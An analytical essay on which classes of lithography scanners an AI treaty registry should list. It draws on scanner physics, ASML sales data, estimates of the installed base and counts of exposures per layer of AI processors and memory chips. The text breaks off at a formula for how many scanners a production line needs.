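# Which lithography tools an AI treaty registry should cover

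## What a lithography registry would do and which machines it could list

A lithography registry is a proposed international list of the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. States that joined a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would declare each listed machine on their territory, report its location and open it to inspection. The idea follows from several draft treaties that would limit the size of the AI systems anyone may train. The largest training runs use many thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, and each chip passes through lithography machines dozens of times during manufacture. No such registry exists yet. Its drafters will have to decide early which machines to list, because the equipment ranges from a few hundred extremely complex machines to thousands of older ones that also make chips for cars and household goods.

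### How a scanner prints a chip

A chip factory, or fab, starts from a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. A coating machine spreads a light-sensitive film called resist over the wafer, which then enters the lithography machine, or scanner. Older and simpler versions are called steppers. Light passes through a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern, and a lens projects the pattern onto a small rectangle of the wafer called a field. The scanner sweeps the light across the field, shifts the wafer, and repeats until it has covered the whole wafer. One full pass over the wafer is called an exposure. Chemicals then wash away part of the resist, an etching machine cuts the pattern into the material underneath, and other machines fill the cuts with metal or insulator.

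The result is one layer, and an advanced chip has dozens, with transistors at the bottom and wiring above. Some layers have much finer features than others. ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, says these print the most intricate layers, while various deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners print the rest. Layers so fine that only the most capable tools can print them are called critical layers.

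The trade name for each generation of a chipmaking process, or node, is a length such as 7 nm or 3 nm. ASML's standard EUV scanners print features down to 13 nm, and chipmakers use them for the node they call 3 nm. If a treaty covered "3 nm equipment", inspectors therefore could not identify it by measuring the machine.

### Resolution and the five tool classes

What an inspector can establish is resolution: the smallest half-pitch a scanner can print in one exposure. In a pattern of equal lines and gaps, the pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, so half the pitch is the width of a line. The formula is

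R = k1 × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k1 is a factor for everything else in the process, such as the resist and the angle of illumination. Engineers can push k1 down, but for a single exposure never below 0.25.

That floor comes from diffraction. A pattern of lines with pitch p splits the light into beams, which spread further apart as the pitch gets finer. The lens has to collect at least two neighbouring beams to form an image. If the light arrives as obliquely as the lens allows, the two beams can enter at opposite edges of the lens, so it can collect both as long as λ/p is no larger than 2 × NA. The smallest pitch is therefore λ/(2 × NA), and the half-pitch is 0.25 × λ/NA.

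The chip industry sorts scanners into five classes by their light source and by what lies between the lens and the wafer. The apertures below are for ASML's highest-resolution models in each class.

| Tool class | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | Resolution at k1 = 0.25 (nm) | Typical price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, standard | 13.5 | 0.33 | 10.2 | about €240 million |
| EUV, High-NA | 13.5 | 0.55 | 6.1 | about $380 million |
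| Immersion ArF | 193 | 1.35 | 35.7 | about €78 million |
| Dry ArF | 193 | 0.93 | 51.9 | about €12 million, averaged over the three dry classes |
| KrF | 248 | 0.93 | 66.7 | as above |
| i-line | 365 | 0.65 | 140 | as above |

The i-line class is the simplest. ASML's product page *TWINSCAN XT:400L* describes an i-line machine that uses a mercury vapour lamp and prints features down to 220 nm. KrF and ArF scanners use lasers named after the gases inside them, krypton fluoride and argon fluoride. In a dry scanner, air fills the gap between lens and wafer, which keeps the numerical aperture below 1. An immersion scanner fills the gap with water, which bends light more strongly and can raise the aperture to 1.35, the highest in the industry according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i*.

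In an EUV scanner, a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second, and the hot tin emits light at 13.5 nm. Almost every known material absorbs that light, so the scanner works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors. According to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, each scanner has over 100,000 parts. The newer High-NA version uses the same wavelength but has a larger numerical aperture.

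Makers advertise resolutions somewhat coarser than the floor. ASML's 13 nm and 8 nm for its two EUV versions correspond to a k1 of about 0.32, and the 65 nm for dry ArF in ASML's *DUV lithography systems* corresponds to about 0.31. A fab willing to accept more defects can print finer lines than the maker advertises for the same scanner, which matters if a treaty sets its threshold at an advertised figure.

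Most of the prices are estimates from ASML's accounts. ASML (2026) reported net sales of €32.7 billion for 2025, of which €8.2 billion came from servicing and upgrading installed machines. That leaves about €24.5 billion for systems, including 327 new and used lithography machines. Roy (2026), in *ASML's Systems Sales Grow in Double Digits*, splits system sales into 48% for EUV, 42% for immersion, 2% for dry ArF, 4% for KrF and 1% for i-line. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* counts 48 EUV and 131 immersion machines. Dividing each class's sales by its machine count gives the average prices for EUV and immersion. The remaining 148 machines, all dry, average roughly €12 million each, or anywhere from €9 million to €14 million because the percentages are rounded. Dry ArF machines cost more than that average and i-line machines less.

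Tom's Hardware puts the price of a current standard EUV scanner at about $180 million. That figure is probably out of date, because ASML's revenue implies a price closer to $270 million, and the two High-NA machines in that year's sales are too few to explain the difference. The High-NA price in the table also comes from Tom's Hardware.

### Several exposures for one layer

The floor on k1 limits a single exposure but not the finished chip, because a fab can build one fine layer out of several coarser steps, which is called multi-patterning. In the simplest version, the fab prints and etches every second line, then coats the wafer again and prints the lines in between. Two immersion exposures at the 35.7 nm floor can in principle give a half-pitch of about 18 nm. In another version, the fab prints a coarse set of lines, deposits a thin film on their sides, and removes the lines, leaving two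 walls of film for each one.

Making 7 nm chips with DUV tools takes longer and introduces more errors than making them with EUV. It requires up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine for EUV, according to Tom's Hardware. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has nevertheless used DUV tools to produce 7 nm processors for Huawei.

Overlay measures how far one printed pattern lands from its intended place on an earlier one. If the second set of lines in the example above lands 3 nm to the left, one gap shrinks from 18 nm to 15 nm and the next grows to 21 nm. Circuits tolerate little of this variation. Tom's Hardware lists an overlay of 1.3 nm for a recent immersion scanner, while ASML specifies 20 nm or better for one of its i-line machines, an error that could close the gap entirely. Overlay is usually better when the same scanner prints both patterns (single-machine overlay) than when two scanners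 from a matched set print one each (matched-machine overlay). Export-control rules already use resolution and overlay to distinguish between scanners.

### What an entry would oblige a party to do

The best available model for a registry entry is the chip register in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Each party would submit, within 120 days, a register of its larger clusters of AI chips, with location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. Each party would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, wait for approval from the treaty's technical body, and let inspectors watch the move. A broken chip would count as working until that body certified its destruction.

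In a registry of scanners, each entry would record one machine's model, serial number, owner, site, wavelength, aperture and overlay, and the same duties of updating, notice and certified scrapping would apply. Listing a machine would not forbid its use. Scanners suit a registry rather better than chips do. There are some 20 million frontier AI chips in the world, and a smuggler can carry a few of them in a suitcase. A High-NA scanner, the extreme case, weighs 150 tonnes, travels in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble on site.

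### Why a treaty about chips would count machines

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking AI chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly spread one training run over many small sites, covert sites may be hard to find, and the supply chain is narrow. But the tracking has to start at production, because a count of chips would miss any made on a line that nobody monitors.

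*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes three ways a state can get such a chip. The state can declare its chipmaking machines but under-report what they produce, hide extra machines inside a declared fab, or build a fab in secret. Baker pairs each route with checks borrowed from nuclear arms control, such as instruments on the machines, continuous monitoring of a fab's gates, and satellite searches for new construction.

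A registry of scanners would help inspectors detect under-reported output, hidden machines and secret fabs. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could use the number of lithography machines to bound a fab's output. Finished wafers per day cannot exceed the number of scanners times the exposures each can make in a day, divided by the exposures each wafer needs. For example, a scanner that handles 295 wafers an hour makes at most 7,080 exposures a day. If a chip needs 34 exposures on scanners of that class, each scanner can account for at most 208 finished wafers a day. To find hidden machines, inspectors would compare serial numbers on the fab floor with the registry. The registry would also help rule out secret fabs, because if every capable scanner is where its owner declared it, none is left for a secret fab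 to use.

That last inference depends on the list being complete. By Baker's account, the early nuclear safeguards system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Inspectors mostly learned about those from intelligence agencies. One advantage of scanners over uranium is that very few companies make them. ASML holds about 83% of the lithography market and all of the EUV segment, so inspectors could check a party's declaration against ASML's delivery records.

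Machines also matter for longer than chips do. Scher and colleagues expect an AI chip to be useful for only a few years, whereas manufacturing capacity keeps producing chips for many years. They worry that a country could join the treaty, build up a chip industry under its protection, and then withdraw.

One argument against the registry is that it addresses a problem that does not exist yet. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that nobody can build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, because such a fab is too large and complex. They expect this to change as the amount of computing power needed to break the agreement falls. Smaller and simpler fabs would then be enough, and tracking chipmaking equipment would become more valuable. Even so, they expect inspectors to start missing hidden data centres before they start missing hidden fabs.

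This is a good reason not to make a registry a treaty's first priority, but a weaker reason to do without one. Their point about size applies to fabs built in secret, not to the two routes that run through declared fabs. For those routes they rely on tracking every chip from fabrication onwards, and a machine count would check that tracking independently. A registry also needs years of records before it can be trusted, so waiting until covert fabs are feasible would mean starting late.

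### Equipment in the existing proposals

None of the main treaty proposals goes through the tool classes one by one and states which to list. Most mention lithography briefly, and any machine they name is an EUV scanner.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed legal text, but it is the least settled on which machines a registry would list. It defines advanced computer chips as those made on a 28 nm or finer process. Its definition of AI chip manufacturing equipment covers anything used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips, including lithography tools, and leaves the full list to an annex that has yet to be written. The commentary on production monitoring names EUV machines as an example of a key input, but an annex built around the 28 nm threshold would reach well past EUV, because fabs print the finest layers of 28 nm chips with immersion scanners.

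The definition is also difficult to apply because it depends on use. Under the draft, parties need the consensus of the treaty's executive council to transfer AI chip equipment to each other, but they can transfer equipment for other advanced chips without restriction. The same immersion scanner can print phone processors one month and AI processors the next with a different set of photomasks, so the annex would have to classify machines by what they can print.

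*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an actual list. It proposes a three-tier register, to be revised as technology advances. The first tier includes EUV and High-NA scanners, chip-design software, measuring tools and some other equipment. The second covers consumables such as EUV photomasks and speciality gases, and the third covers packaging machines. Immersion scanners and the older classes are not listed. But the first tier also includes key optics and lasers, such as Zeiss lenses and Cymer lasers, which are also used in DUV scanners. Taken literally, the register would cover an immersion scanner's laser but not the scanner itself. The paper offers the tiers as examples of what a register could include, and gives no argument for leaving the other classes out.

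Baker proposes that states tell an international body which cutting-edge AI chips they hold and where, with technical details and an identifier for each, and do the same for the machines that produce such chips. This would amount to a registry. Baker calls the choice of which equipment to monitor "an open question". Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors look for EUV machines as a sign of what a fab can produce. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists control of critical equipment as a possible intervention, with EUV as the example. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, only those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues include export controls on fab equipment, and three others provide for fab inspections.

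In July 2026, Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten argued in the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* that only organisations which develop AI safely and under democratic control should be able to buy ASML's most advanced scanners. Van Gerven (2026), in *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports*, replied that only international agreements can meaningfully restrain AI. Under either approach, somebody must still decide which scanners count as "most advanced".

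### A test for listing a class

A usable rule is to list a class of machines if omitting it would open a route to undeclared AI chips, and the benefit of that route to a violator would outweigh the burden of covering the class. Secret chips can't be measured in the same units as inspectors' time and industry's patience, so applying the rule takes judgment rather than calculation. Whoever applies it must still justify listing each class, and the result depends on which other classes are already listed. Four properties of a class determine whether it should be included.

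The first criterion is need, meaning whether an AI chip has layers that require this class of machine. A chip is useless with one layer missing, so a violator must have access to a suitable machine for every layer. Inspectors therefore do not have to control every class, because firm control of one that the violator cannot do without would be enough.

Whether a violator needs a listed machine depends on the available substitutes. Listing a machine is much less effective if an unlisted one can do the same work, as immersion scanners can for EUV through multi-patterning. Leaving a class of machines off the list matters less if a listed machine can do their work, because the omission gives the violator nothing new.

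A class of machine is scarce if few exist, few companies can make more, and it is hard to acquire one without leaving a trace. A registry of a scarce class can be nearly complete, so even one missing machine would be a reason to investigate. Among thousands of old machines that have each had several owners, some will be missing for innocent reasons, so inspectors will learn little from the gaps.

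The last property is the share of unrelated use, meaning the part of a machine class's work that has nothing to do with AI. This share accounts for most of the registry's burden. Where it is high, inspectors spend their visits at factories that make car chips and sensors, whose owners gain nothing from the treaty and have trade secrets to protect. A high share also makes it easier for a violator to present a scanner bought for secret production as one more machine for ordinary chips.

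## How many machines there are in each class and where they stand

How scarce a class is depends on its installed base, meaning all the machines in use or usable. Nobody publishes that number, but one can estimate it by totaling ASML's published yearly sales in each class, adding other makers' sales and subtracting scrapped machines. This gives about 325 EUV scanners, between 1,400 and 2,000 immersion scanners, and perhaps 7,000 to 11,000 machines in the three dry classes.

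### What ASML sells in a year

ASML's headline figure for 2025 is 535 systems, but 208 of those are metrology and inspection tools, which check printed wafers and print nothing themselves. ASML (2025) gives the split in its accounts:

| Units sold | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, High-NA | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| EUV, standard | 53 | 42 | 44 |
| Immersion ArF | 125 | 129 | 131 |
| Dry ArF | 32 | 28 | 16 |
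| KrF | 184 | 152 | 78 |
| i-line | 55 | 65 | 54 |
| **All lithography** | **449** | **418** | **327** |
| Metrology and inspection | 151 | 165 | 208 |

One year's sales are a poor guide to the dry classes. ASML's KrF sales halved between 2024 and 2025, and TechInsights' *Scanner & Stepper shipments growth continues into 2026* (2026) reports weak industry-wide demand for KrF and ArF tools in 2025. ASML's accounts also show large price differences within the dry group. In 2025 a dry ArF machine sold for about €27 million on average, a KrF machine for €13 million and an i-line machine for less than €6 million.

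These totals include used machines that ASML bought back and resold. ASML (2026) reports 38 such sales in 2024 and 27 in 2025, so adding up yearly sales counts some machines twice.

### From sales to machines in use

There were about 325 EUV machines at the end of 2025, give or take 15. ASML had shipped 100 by the end of 2020. It sold about 40 a year in 2021 and 2022, and 145 over the next three years. RTÉ reports that ASML's finance chief expects the company to ship 60 standard EUV machines in 2026, which would bring the fleet to about 385 by the end of that year, and to have capacity for 80 in 2027.

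For the other classes, older sales matter more, and so does the assumed lifetime. Let S be a class's sales in 2023–2025, a its average yearly sales before that, and L the lifetime in years. The number still in use is then

N = S + a × (L − 3)

Heavy Chinese buying raised ASML's recent sales, so the estimates below assume that a was between half and three quarters of the 2023–2025 average. They can count at most about 20 years of immersion scanner sales and about 25 years of dry ArF scanner sales, because that is how long ago each entered volume production.

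| ASML machines in use, end of 2025 | 10-year lifetime | 20-year lifetime | 30-year lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | about 325 | about 325 | about 325 |
| Immersion ArF | 830–1,060 | 1,480–2,020 | 1,480–2,020 |
| Dry ArF | 160–210 | 290–400 | 350–490 |
| KrF | 900–1,140 | 1,590–2,170 | 2,280–3,210 |
| i-line | 380–480 | 670–910 | 960–1,350 |

The choice of lifetime changes the KrF count by a factor of more than two but does not affect the EUV count. The evidence favours the longest lifetime. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, approximately 95% of systems sold in the last 30 years are still in use. Nearly all PAS 5500 machines, which ASML introduced in the early 1990s, are still running. ASML plans to support them until at least 2035, and to do so it has had to redesign obsolete electronics and recover lost documentation as its experienced engineers retire. The company has an interest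 in showing that its machines last, but even if only 80% survived, the KrF and i-line counts would be higher than those based on a 20-year lifetime.

The 30-year figures should be roughly 13% lower, because about 5% of the machines are gone and about 9% of ASML's recent lithography sales were resales. That leaves 1,300 to 1,750 ASML immersion scanners and 3,100 to 4,400 dry machines. The i-line figure is the least certain, because i-line was the leading class in the early 1990s and ASML may well have sold more i-line machines then than it does now.

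Machines from the two Japanese makers, Nikon and Canon, are harder to count. Canon has recently sold around 200 machines a year, all KrF and i-line, and Nikon a few dozen across every class except EUV. Both companies were bigger than ASML for much of the 1990s. If the two together averaged 150 to 250 machines a year over 30 years, and nine in ten survive, they add 4,000 to 7,000 dry machines to the world total. This is a guess, and it could be off by several thousand.

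Nikon's immersion scanners probably number between 100 and 250. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous author who claims 30 years in the field, says they are as good as ASML's but that Nikon cannot get them into advanced fabs. None of these figures include tools made by Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reports that one such company, Naura, the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment, has only now started developing lithography tools.

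### What kinds of site hold them

| Group | Machines from all makers, end of 2025 | Sites | Kinds of site |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 310–340 | 15–25 | Leading-edge logic, advanced memory, a few research centres |
| Immersion ArF | 1,400–2,000 | 60–200 | The same, plus other memory fabs and the finer mature 300 mm fabs |
| Dry ArF, KrF, i-line | 7,000–11,000 | Several hundred at least | All of these, plus coarser 300 mm fabs, 200 mm fabs and small specialist lines |

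The site numbers are rougher than the machine numbers. Five companies use EUV scanners in volume production: TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel. Each has only a handful of campuses with them. High-NA machines are fewer still, and the four that ASML booked in 2025 went to customers' research facilities. ASML expects them to start supporting volume production in 2027. The range for immersion sites assumes 10 to 25 immersion scanners per fab, though a big memory fab may have more and a research centre may have only one.

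Wafer size is the clearest way to divide the sites. EUV and immersion scanners are built for 300 mm wafers, so a fab that processes only 200 mm wafers has only dry machines. Many of the older machines are in such fabs. According to ASML, PAS 5500 machines are mostly used for car parts, consumer electronics and other products that do not need fine features, and they produce around two thirds of the components in a recent smartphone.

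ASML's accounts divide customers only into logic and memory. Memory makers bought 30% of the units ASML sold in 2023–2025, a count that includes metrology tools, and accounted for 34% of system revenue. The logic share includes both factories that make AI processors and factories that make car chips, so it doesn't show how many machines are used at the leading edge.

### Which countries hold them

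ASML reports sales by the location of the customer's factory, whoever owns it, but gives only their value in euros. From 2023 to 2025, China accounted for 30% of its net sales, South Korea 24%, Taiwan 23% and the United States 13%. Japan accounted for about 4%, as did Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, and Singapore accounted for 1%.

Spending is a poor guide to how many machines a country has, because one EUV scanner costs as much as 40 i-line machines. Taiwan and South Korea buy many EUV scanners, while export controls keep China from getting them, so China's share of the machines is larger than its share of spending. Japan's share of the machines is also larger than it looks, because Nikon and Canon supplied much of its older equipment.

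China probably bought about 63% of ASML's non-EUV systems by value in 2025. This estimate rests on a reported 33% share of ASML's sales, which sources describe differently. Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) calls it a share of total sales, and Tom's Hardware calls it a share of units. Neither description fits ASML's accounts, in which China's share of total net sales is 29%. The 33% is most likely China's share of system sales by value, excluding service, which would mean China spent about €8.1 billion on systems, none of it on EUV. The same calculation for 2024, using Tom's Hardware's figure of 41%, gives 66%. ASML expects China's share of sales to fall to about 20% in 2026, so this dominance may not last.

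### The two figures for China

Two numbers circulate for the Chinese fleet: 350 immersion scanners and 1,400 ASML machines in all.

The estimate that China has 350 immersion scanners comes from @lithos_graphein, who values the fleet at over $25 billion but does not explain how they reached 350. The estimate is plausible given ASML's sales. If China's share of immersion scanners by number matched its share of non-EUV sales by value, it received about 170 of them in 2024 and 2025. The other 180 would be 10% to 15% of ASML's immersion sales before 2024. A fleet of 350 would be about a fifth of the world's immersion scanners.

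The second figure has a better source but is easy to misread. Shen Bo, the president of ASML's Chinese business, gave it in an interview for TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). It includes metrology tools, so it is not a count of scanners. A follow-up by Li (2023) adds that deliveries began in 1988 and that ASML expected to reach this total by the end of 2023, so the figure is three years old.

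The number of scanners among the 1,400 is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* (2023) presumed fewer than 600. That presumption rested mainly on a report that China would have 600 DUV machines by the end of 2025, which ASML corrected by explaining that 600 was its target for yearly production worldwide. Lithography machines made up 75% of the units ASML sold worldwide in 2023 and 61% in 2025. Applying those shares to the 1,400 gives between 850 and 1,050 scanners. China probably bought about 420 more in 2024 and 2025, by the same reasoning as for immersion, which brings the total to between 1,250 and 1,500 ASML scanners in China. This total excludes Nikon, Canon and Chinese machines.

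### What the makers know

ASML knows almost everything a registry would need to record about a new machine. Its staff install and test the scanner on site, and it comes with a 12-month warranty. Many customers then buy service contracts, and some pay ASML to move a machine to another fab. Under one maintenance plan, ASML counts the pulses fired by each light source and bills customers monthly by the count. The counts show how heavily each machine is used, and inspectors could compare them with a fab's declared output. I-line machines have no pulse counts because their lamps shine continuously.

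ASML's knowledge stops at the machine's purpose. The company states that it does not always know which products its customers make.

A dispute in 2026 tested the claim that ASML can account for its EUV machines. The Trump administration told ASML it was concerned that one of the company's most advanced machines had reached China, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China* (Chen, 2026). ASML replied that this was impossible (*The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, TechSpot, 2026). Its answer is credible because there are only about 325 machines and all of them depend on ASML for parts. But outsiders cannot check it, since the records belong to the company. A registry with serial numbers and site visits would let a third party settle such a dispute within weeks.

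ASML's knowledge of immersion scanners in China depends on permission to service them. ASML China's president, Shen, said in 2023 that the Chinese business would concentrate on maintenance and service (Fan, 2023, *ASML China to Focus on Maintenance, Service, President Says*). The company planned to hire about 300 more people there in 2026, including service and installation engineers (Liu, 2026, *ASML to Add 300 Staff in China This Year*).

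The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, could end that work by barring ASML from selling or servicing machines in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. @lithos_graphein, who opposes the bill, says that only the Senate version would cut off servicing, and warns that local firms would then maintain the 350 scanners and learn to copy them. A servicing ban would also leave ASML unable to track about a fifth of the world's immersion scanners, and its records of them would immediately start to go out of date. Treaty drafters who want those records should ask for a copy before any such ban takes effect.

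### The second-hand market

Owners can sell a scanner to anyone export law allows. ASML has no general commitment to buy machines back, but it buys, refurbishes and resells them when another customer wants one. This business may be growing. ASML bought back more machines in 2025 than in 2024, and heise online's *Lithography systems* reports that 12 of the 79 machines sold in the first quarter of 2026 were refurbished, about twice the share of used machines in 2025.

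ASML took €576 million for used systems in 2025, or about €21 million for each of the 27 used lithography machines. Some of that money may have come from used metrology tools, but the average is still high enough to suggest that the lithography machines included immersion scanners.

ASML probably handles only a small part of the trade in used machines. If a dry machine is resold once every 20 years on average, 350 to 550 are resold each year, about ten times as many as ASML resells. The rest are sold through brokers or directly from one factory to another. A buyer who employs independent engineers and takes spare parts from scrapped machines never has to contact the maker.

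KrF and i-line machines are the hardest to trace. They are cheap enough for a small firm to buy, and nobody knows how many are for sale, in warehouses or already broken up for parts. A registry that listed them would have to start with a census of every fab and dealer in the member states, because sales records show only where the machines first went.

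## Which layers of an AI chip each tool class prints

Whether a census of thousands of old machines is worth the effort depends on what they contribute to making an AI chip. These machines, the three dry classes, probably make about a third of all exposures on a current AI processor. A finer scanner could do almost all of that work at a higher cost, but the dry classes cannot print the chip's finest layers.

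The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC makes most current AI processors on its 5 nm family of processes, which includes a refinement called 4 nm, or on its 3 nm family. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* lists Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 among the AI chips on 3 nm. A wafer needs one exposure for each photomask in the chip's set, so the number of masks equals the number of exposures.

### From the transistor to the top metal

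In these processes a transistor has a fin, a thin upright ridge of silicon that carries the current, and a gate, a strip across the fin that switches the current on and off. Fabs make the fins first. The fins stand less than 30 nm apart, too close for a single immersion exposure, so the fab prints coarser lines with an immersion scanner and then uses sidewall films twice to turn each line into four. Another exposure marks the fins the circuit does not need, and an etching machine removes them. James, a contributing editor at the trade magazine *Semiconductor Digest*, reports that TSMC's 5 nm process uses EUV for cut layers like this one.

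The fab also has to implant the wafer, which means firing charged atoms into chosen regions to set how the transistors there behave. For each implant, resist shields the rest of the wafer. These layers do not need fine tools, because one opening in the resist usually covers many transistors, and its edge only has to fall somewhere in the insulating strip between regions. They also need thick resist to stop the atoms, and coarse scanners are better at exposing thick resist. The depth of focus, meaning the range of heights over which the image stays sharp, is

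D = k2 × λ / NA²

where k2 is another process factor. For the same k2, an i-line scanner with an aperture of 0.65 has about seven times the depth of focus of a standard EUV scanner. Fabs therefore print most implant layers with KrF scanners and use dry ArF where the openings are small.

The gates come next, and in TSMC's 5 nm process they repeat every 48 nm, according to the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering. Half of that is 24 nm, which is below the 35.7 nm limit of a single immersion exposure, so a fab must either use multi-patterning or print the gates with EUV. TSMC used EUV for some of this work, according to a report on a TSMC conference paper by SemiWiki, a chip-industry site. Several immersion layers then mark out where the two types of transistor get their different metals and crystals.

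Metal-filled holes called contacts connect the transistors to the wiring, and similar holes called vias connect one level of wiring to the next. The holes are small in both directions and must land on targets only a few tens of nanometres wide. Contact and via layers were among the first to move to EUV. Harry Levinson, a lithography specialist quoted by the industry association SEMI, expected fabs to use EUV at 7 nm mainly for contacts, vias and cuts, and to extend it to the metal lines at 5 nm.

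Wiring takes up a large part of the mask set. A model of a 5 nm process from the Belgian research centre imec (Firrincielli, 2023) has 14 levels of metal, the finest with a pitch of 28 nm. Each level needs at least one mask for the lines and another for the vias, so the wiring takes at least 28 exposures. EUV prints the lowest levels, where the wires are narrowest. James estimates that one EUV exposure of a 30 nm pitch metal layer replaces either two rounds of sidewall films or three immersion exposures, plus a couple of cuts.

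Higher up, the wires get wider, so fabs can print them with coarser tools. In *Technology Strategy to Drive Moore's Law into Next Decade*, van den Brink (2021), then ASML's technology chief, gives the finest half-pitch for each tool class. Doubling those figures gives the smallest pitch that a single exposure can print: 76 nm for immersion, 114 nm for dry ArF and 160 nm for KrF. The top wires distribute power across the whole chip. Designers make them wide and thick to reduce resistance, and etching thick metal again requires thick resist. Above these wires, the fab opens holes in a protective coating to expose the pads that connect the chip to its package. The pads are tens of micrometres across, roughly a hundred times the width of the 220 nm line that an i-line scanner can print.

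### How many exposures each class makes

The EUV layer count is the best documented. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that a 3 nm wafer takes about 70 masks, 20 of them EUV. *End Markets, Wafer Demand and Lithography Spending* (Harchandani, ASML, 2024) gives an average of 19 to 21 EUV exposures in 2025 for advanced logic, which ASML defines as 7 nm and finer. That average includes older processes with fewer EUV layers, so some of the newest wafers presumably take more than 21.

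WikiChip puts the number of EUV layers in TSMC's 5 nm process at 11 to 13, and Shilov (2019), in *TSMC's 5nm EUV Process Technology*, says up to 14. For the total number of masks, Jones (2018) forecast 70, while Semiconductor Engineering reported about 81 in 2020, down from about 87 at 7 nm. The figure of 81 is more credible because Jones was modelling a process that had not yet reached production. Even with 70 layers, a wafer would take 12 weeks to finish at the 1.2 days per mask layer that van den Brink assumes.

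EUV use grew between 5 nm and 3 nm because more layers became too fine for immersion. The finest of them approached the limits of EUV. In 2020, Semiconductor Engineering put the practical limit for one EUV exposure at a pitch of 30 to 32 nm, and the roadmap in van den Brink's presentation gives metal pitches of 21 to 24 nm for 3 nm chips. For a layer with a pitch below that limit, a fab can split the pattern between two EUV exposures or use a wider pitch.

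There are no comparable published counts for the DUV classes, so the table below is an estimate. It starts from Patel's totals and divides the other 50 exposures according to each layer's pitch and purpose.

| Layers of a 3 nm processor | EUV | Immersion ArF | Dry ArF | KrF | i-line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fins and fin cuts | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Implants | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Gates, gate cuts and transistor materials | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
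| Contacts | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finest metal levels and their vias | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle metal levels and their vias | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper metal levels, resistors and capacitors | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Thick top metal, protective coating and pads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total of 70** | **20** | **25** | **5** | **17** | **3** |
| Plausible range | 19–21 | 20–32 | 0–10 | 12–24 | 2–6 |

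The split between dry ArF and KrF is the least certain, because a fab can print many layers with either and often chooses based on which machines it already owns. The total number of exposures also varies between products, since designers choose how many metal levels and transistor types to use. A 5 nm wafer has fewer EUV exposures and more immersion ones.

ASML expects advanced logic to average 25 to 30 EUV exposures by 2030, but it counts each High-NA exposure as two standard ones. Since it forecasts four to six High-NA exposures, the actual number of passes would be only about 20 to 25. Calculating scanner capacity from ASML's figure without correcting for this would underestimate how much a fab could produce.

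### Memory chips

An AI processor is of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside it in the same package. The chips are dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor. They are stacked during packaging, but they are first made in a fab like any other chip.

DRAM uses far fewer EUV exposures than logic. By Harchandani's figures, it averages five per wafer in 2025, rising to between seven and ten in 2030. HBM hardly changes the number of exposures per wafer. In Insider Monkey's *ASML Holding N.V. (NASDAQ:ASML) Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), an ASML executive explains that an HBM chip is very similar to ordinary DRAM but larger, so the same amount of memory takes more wafers.

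The count is low partly because most of a DRAM chip is a regular grid, which suits immersion multi-patterning. In 2020, informed observers still disagreed about whether memory makers needed EUV. SemiWiki's *Economics in the 3D Era* (2020) predicted that Samsung and SK Hynix would use it and Micron would not. In *Revisiting how many EUV wafers per day*, Chen, a moderator of SemiWiki's forum, argued that EUV would not raise productivity, because the angled light that DRAM patterns require would restrict each exposure to a narrow strip. All three companies have since adopted EUV despite Chen's objection, but their hesitation suggests that losing EUV would hurt a memory maker less than a processor maker.

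The rest of a DRAM chip consists of control circuits around the grid. SemiWiki attributes an earlier jump in DRAM mask counts to these circuits, which came to need more types of transistor. Extra types mostly mean extra implant layers, which KrF scanners print. DRAM has only a few levels of metal. A reasonable guess for one DRAM wafer is five EUV exposures, 20 immersion, three dry ArF, 20 KrF and three i-line. The immersion and KrF figures could each be off by five or more.

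### How many scanners a production line needs

With these counts one can work out how many scanners of each class a fab requires:

N = W × E × (1 + r) / (T × H × U)

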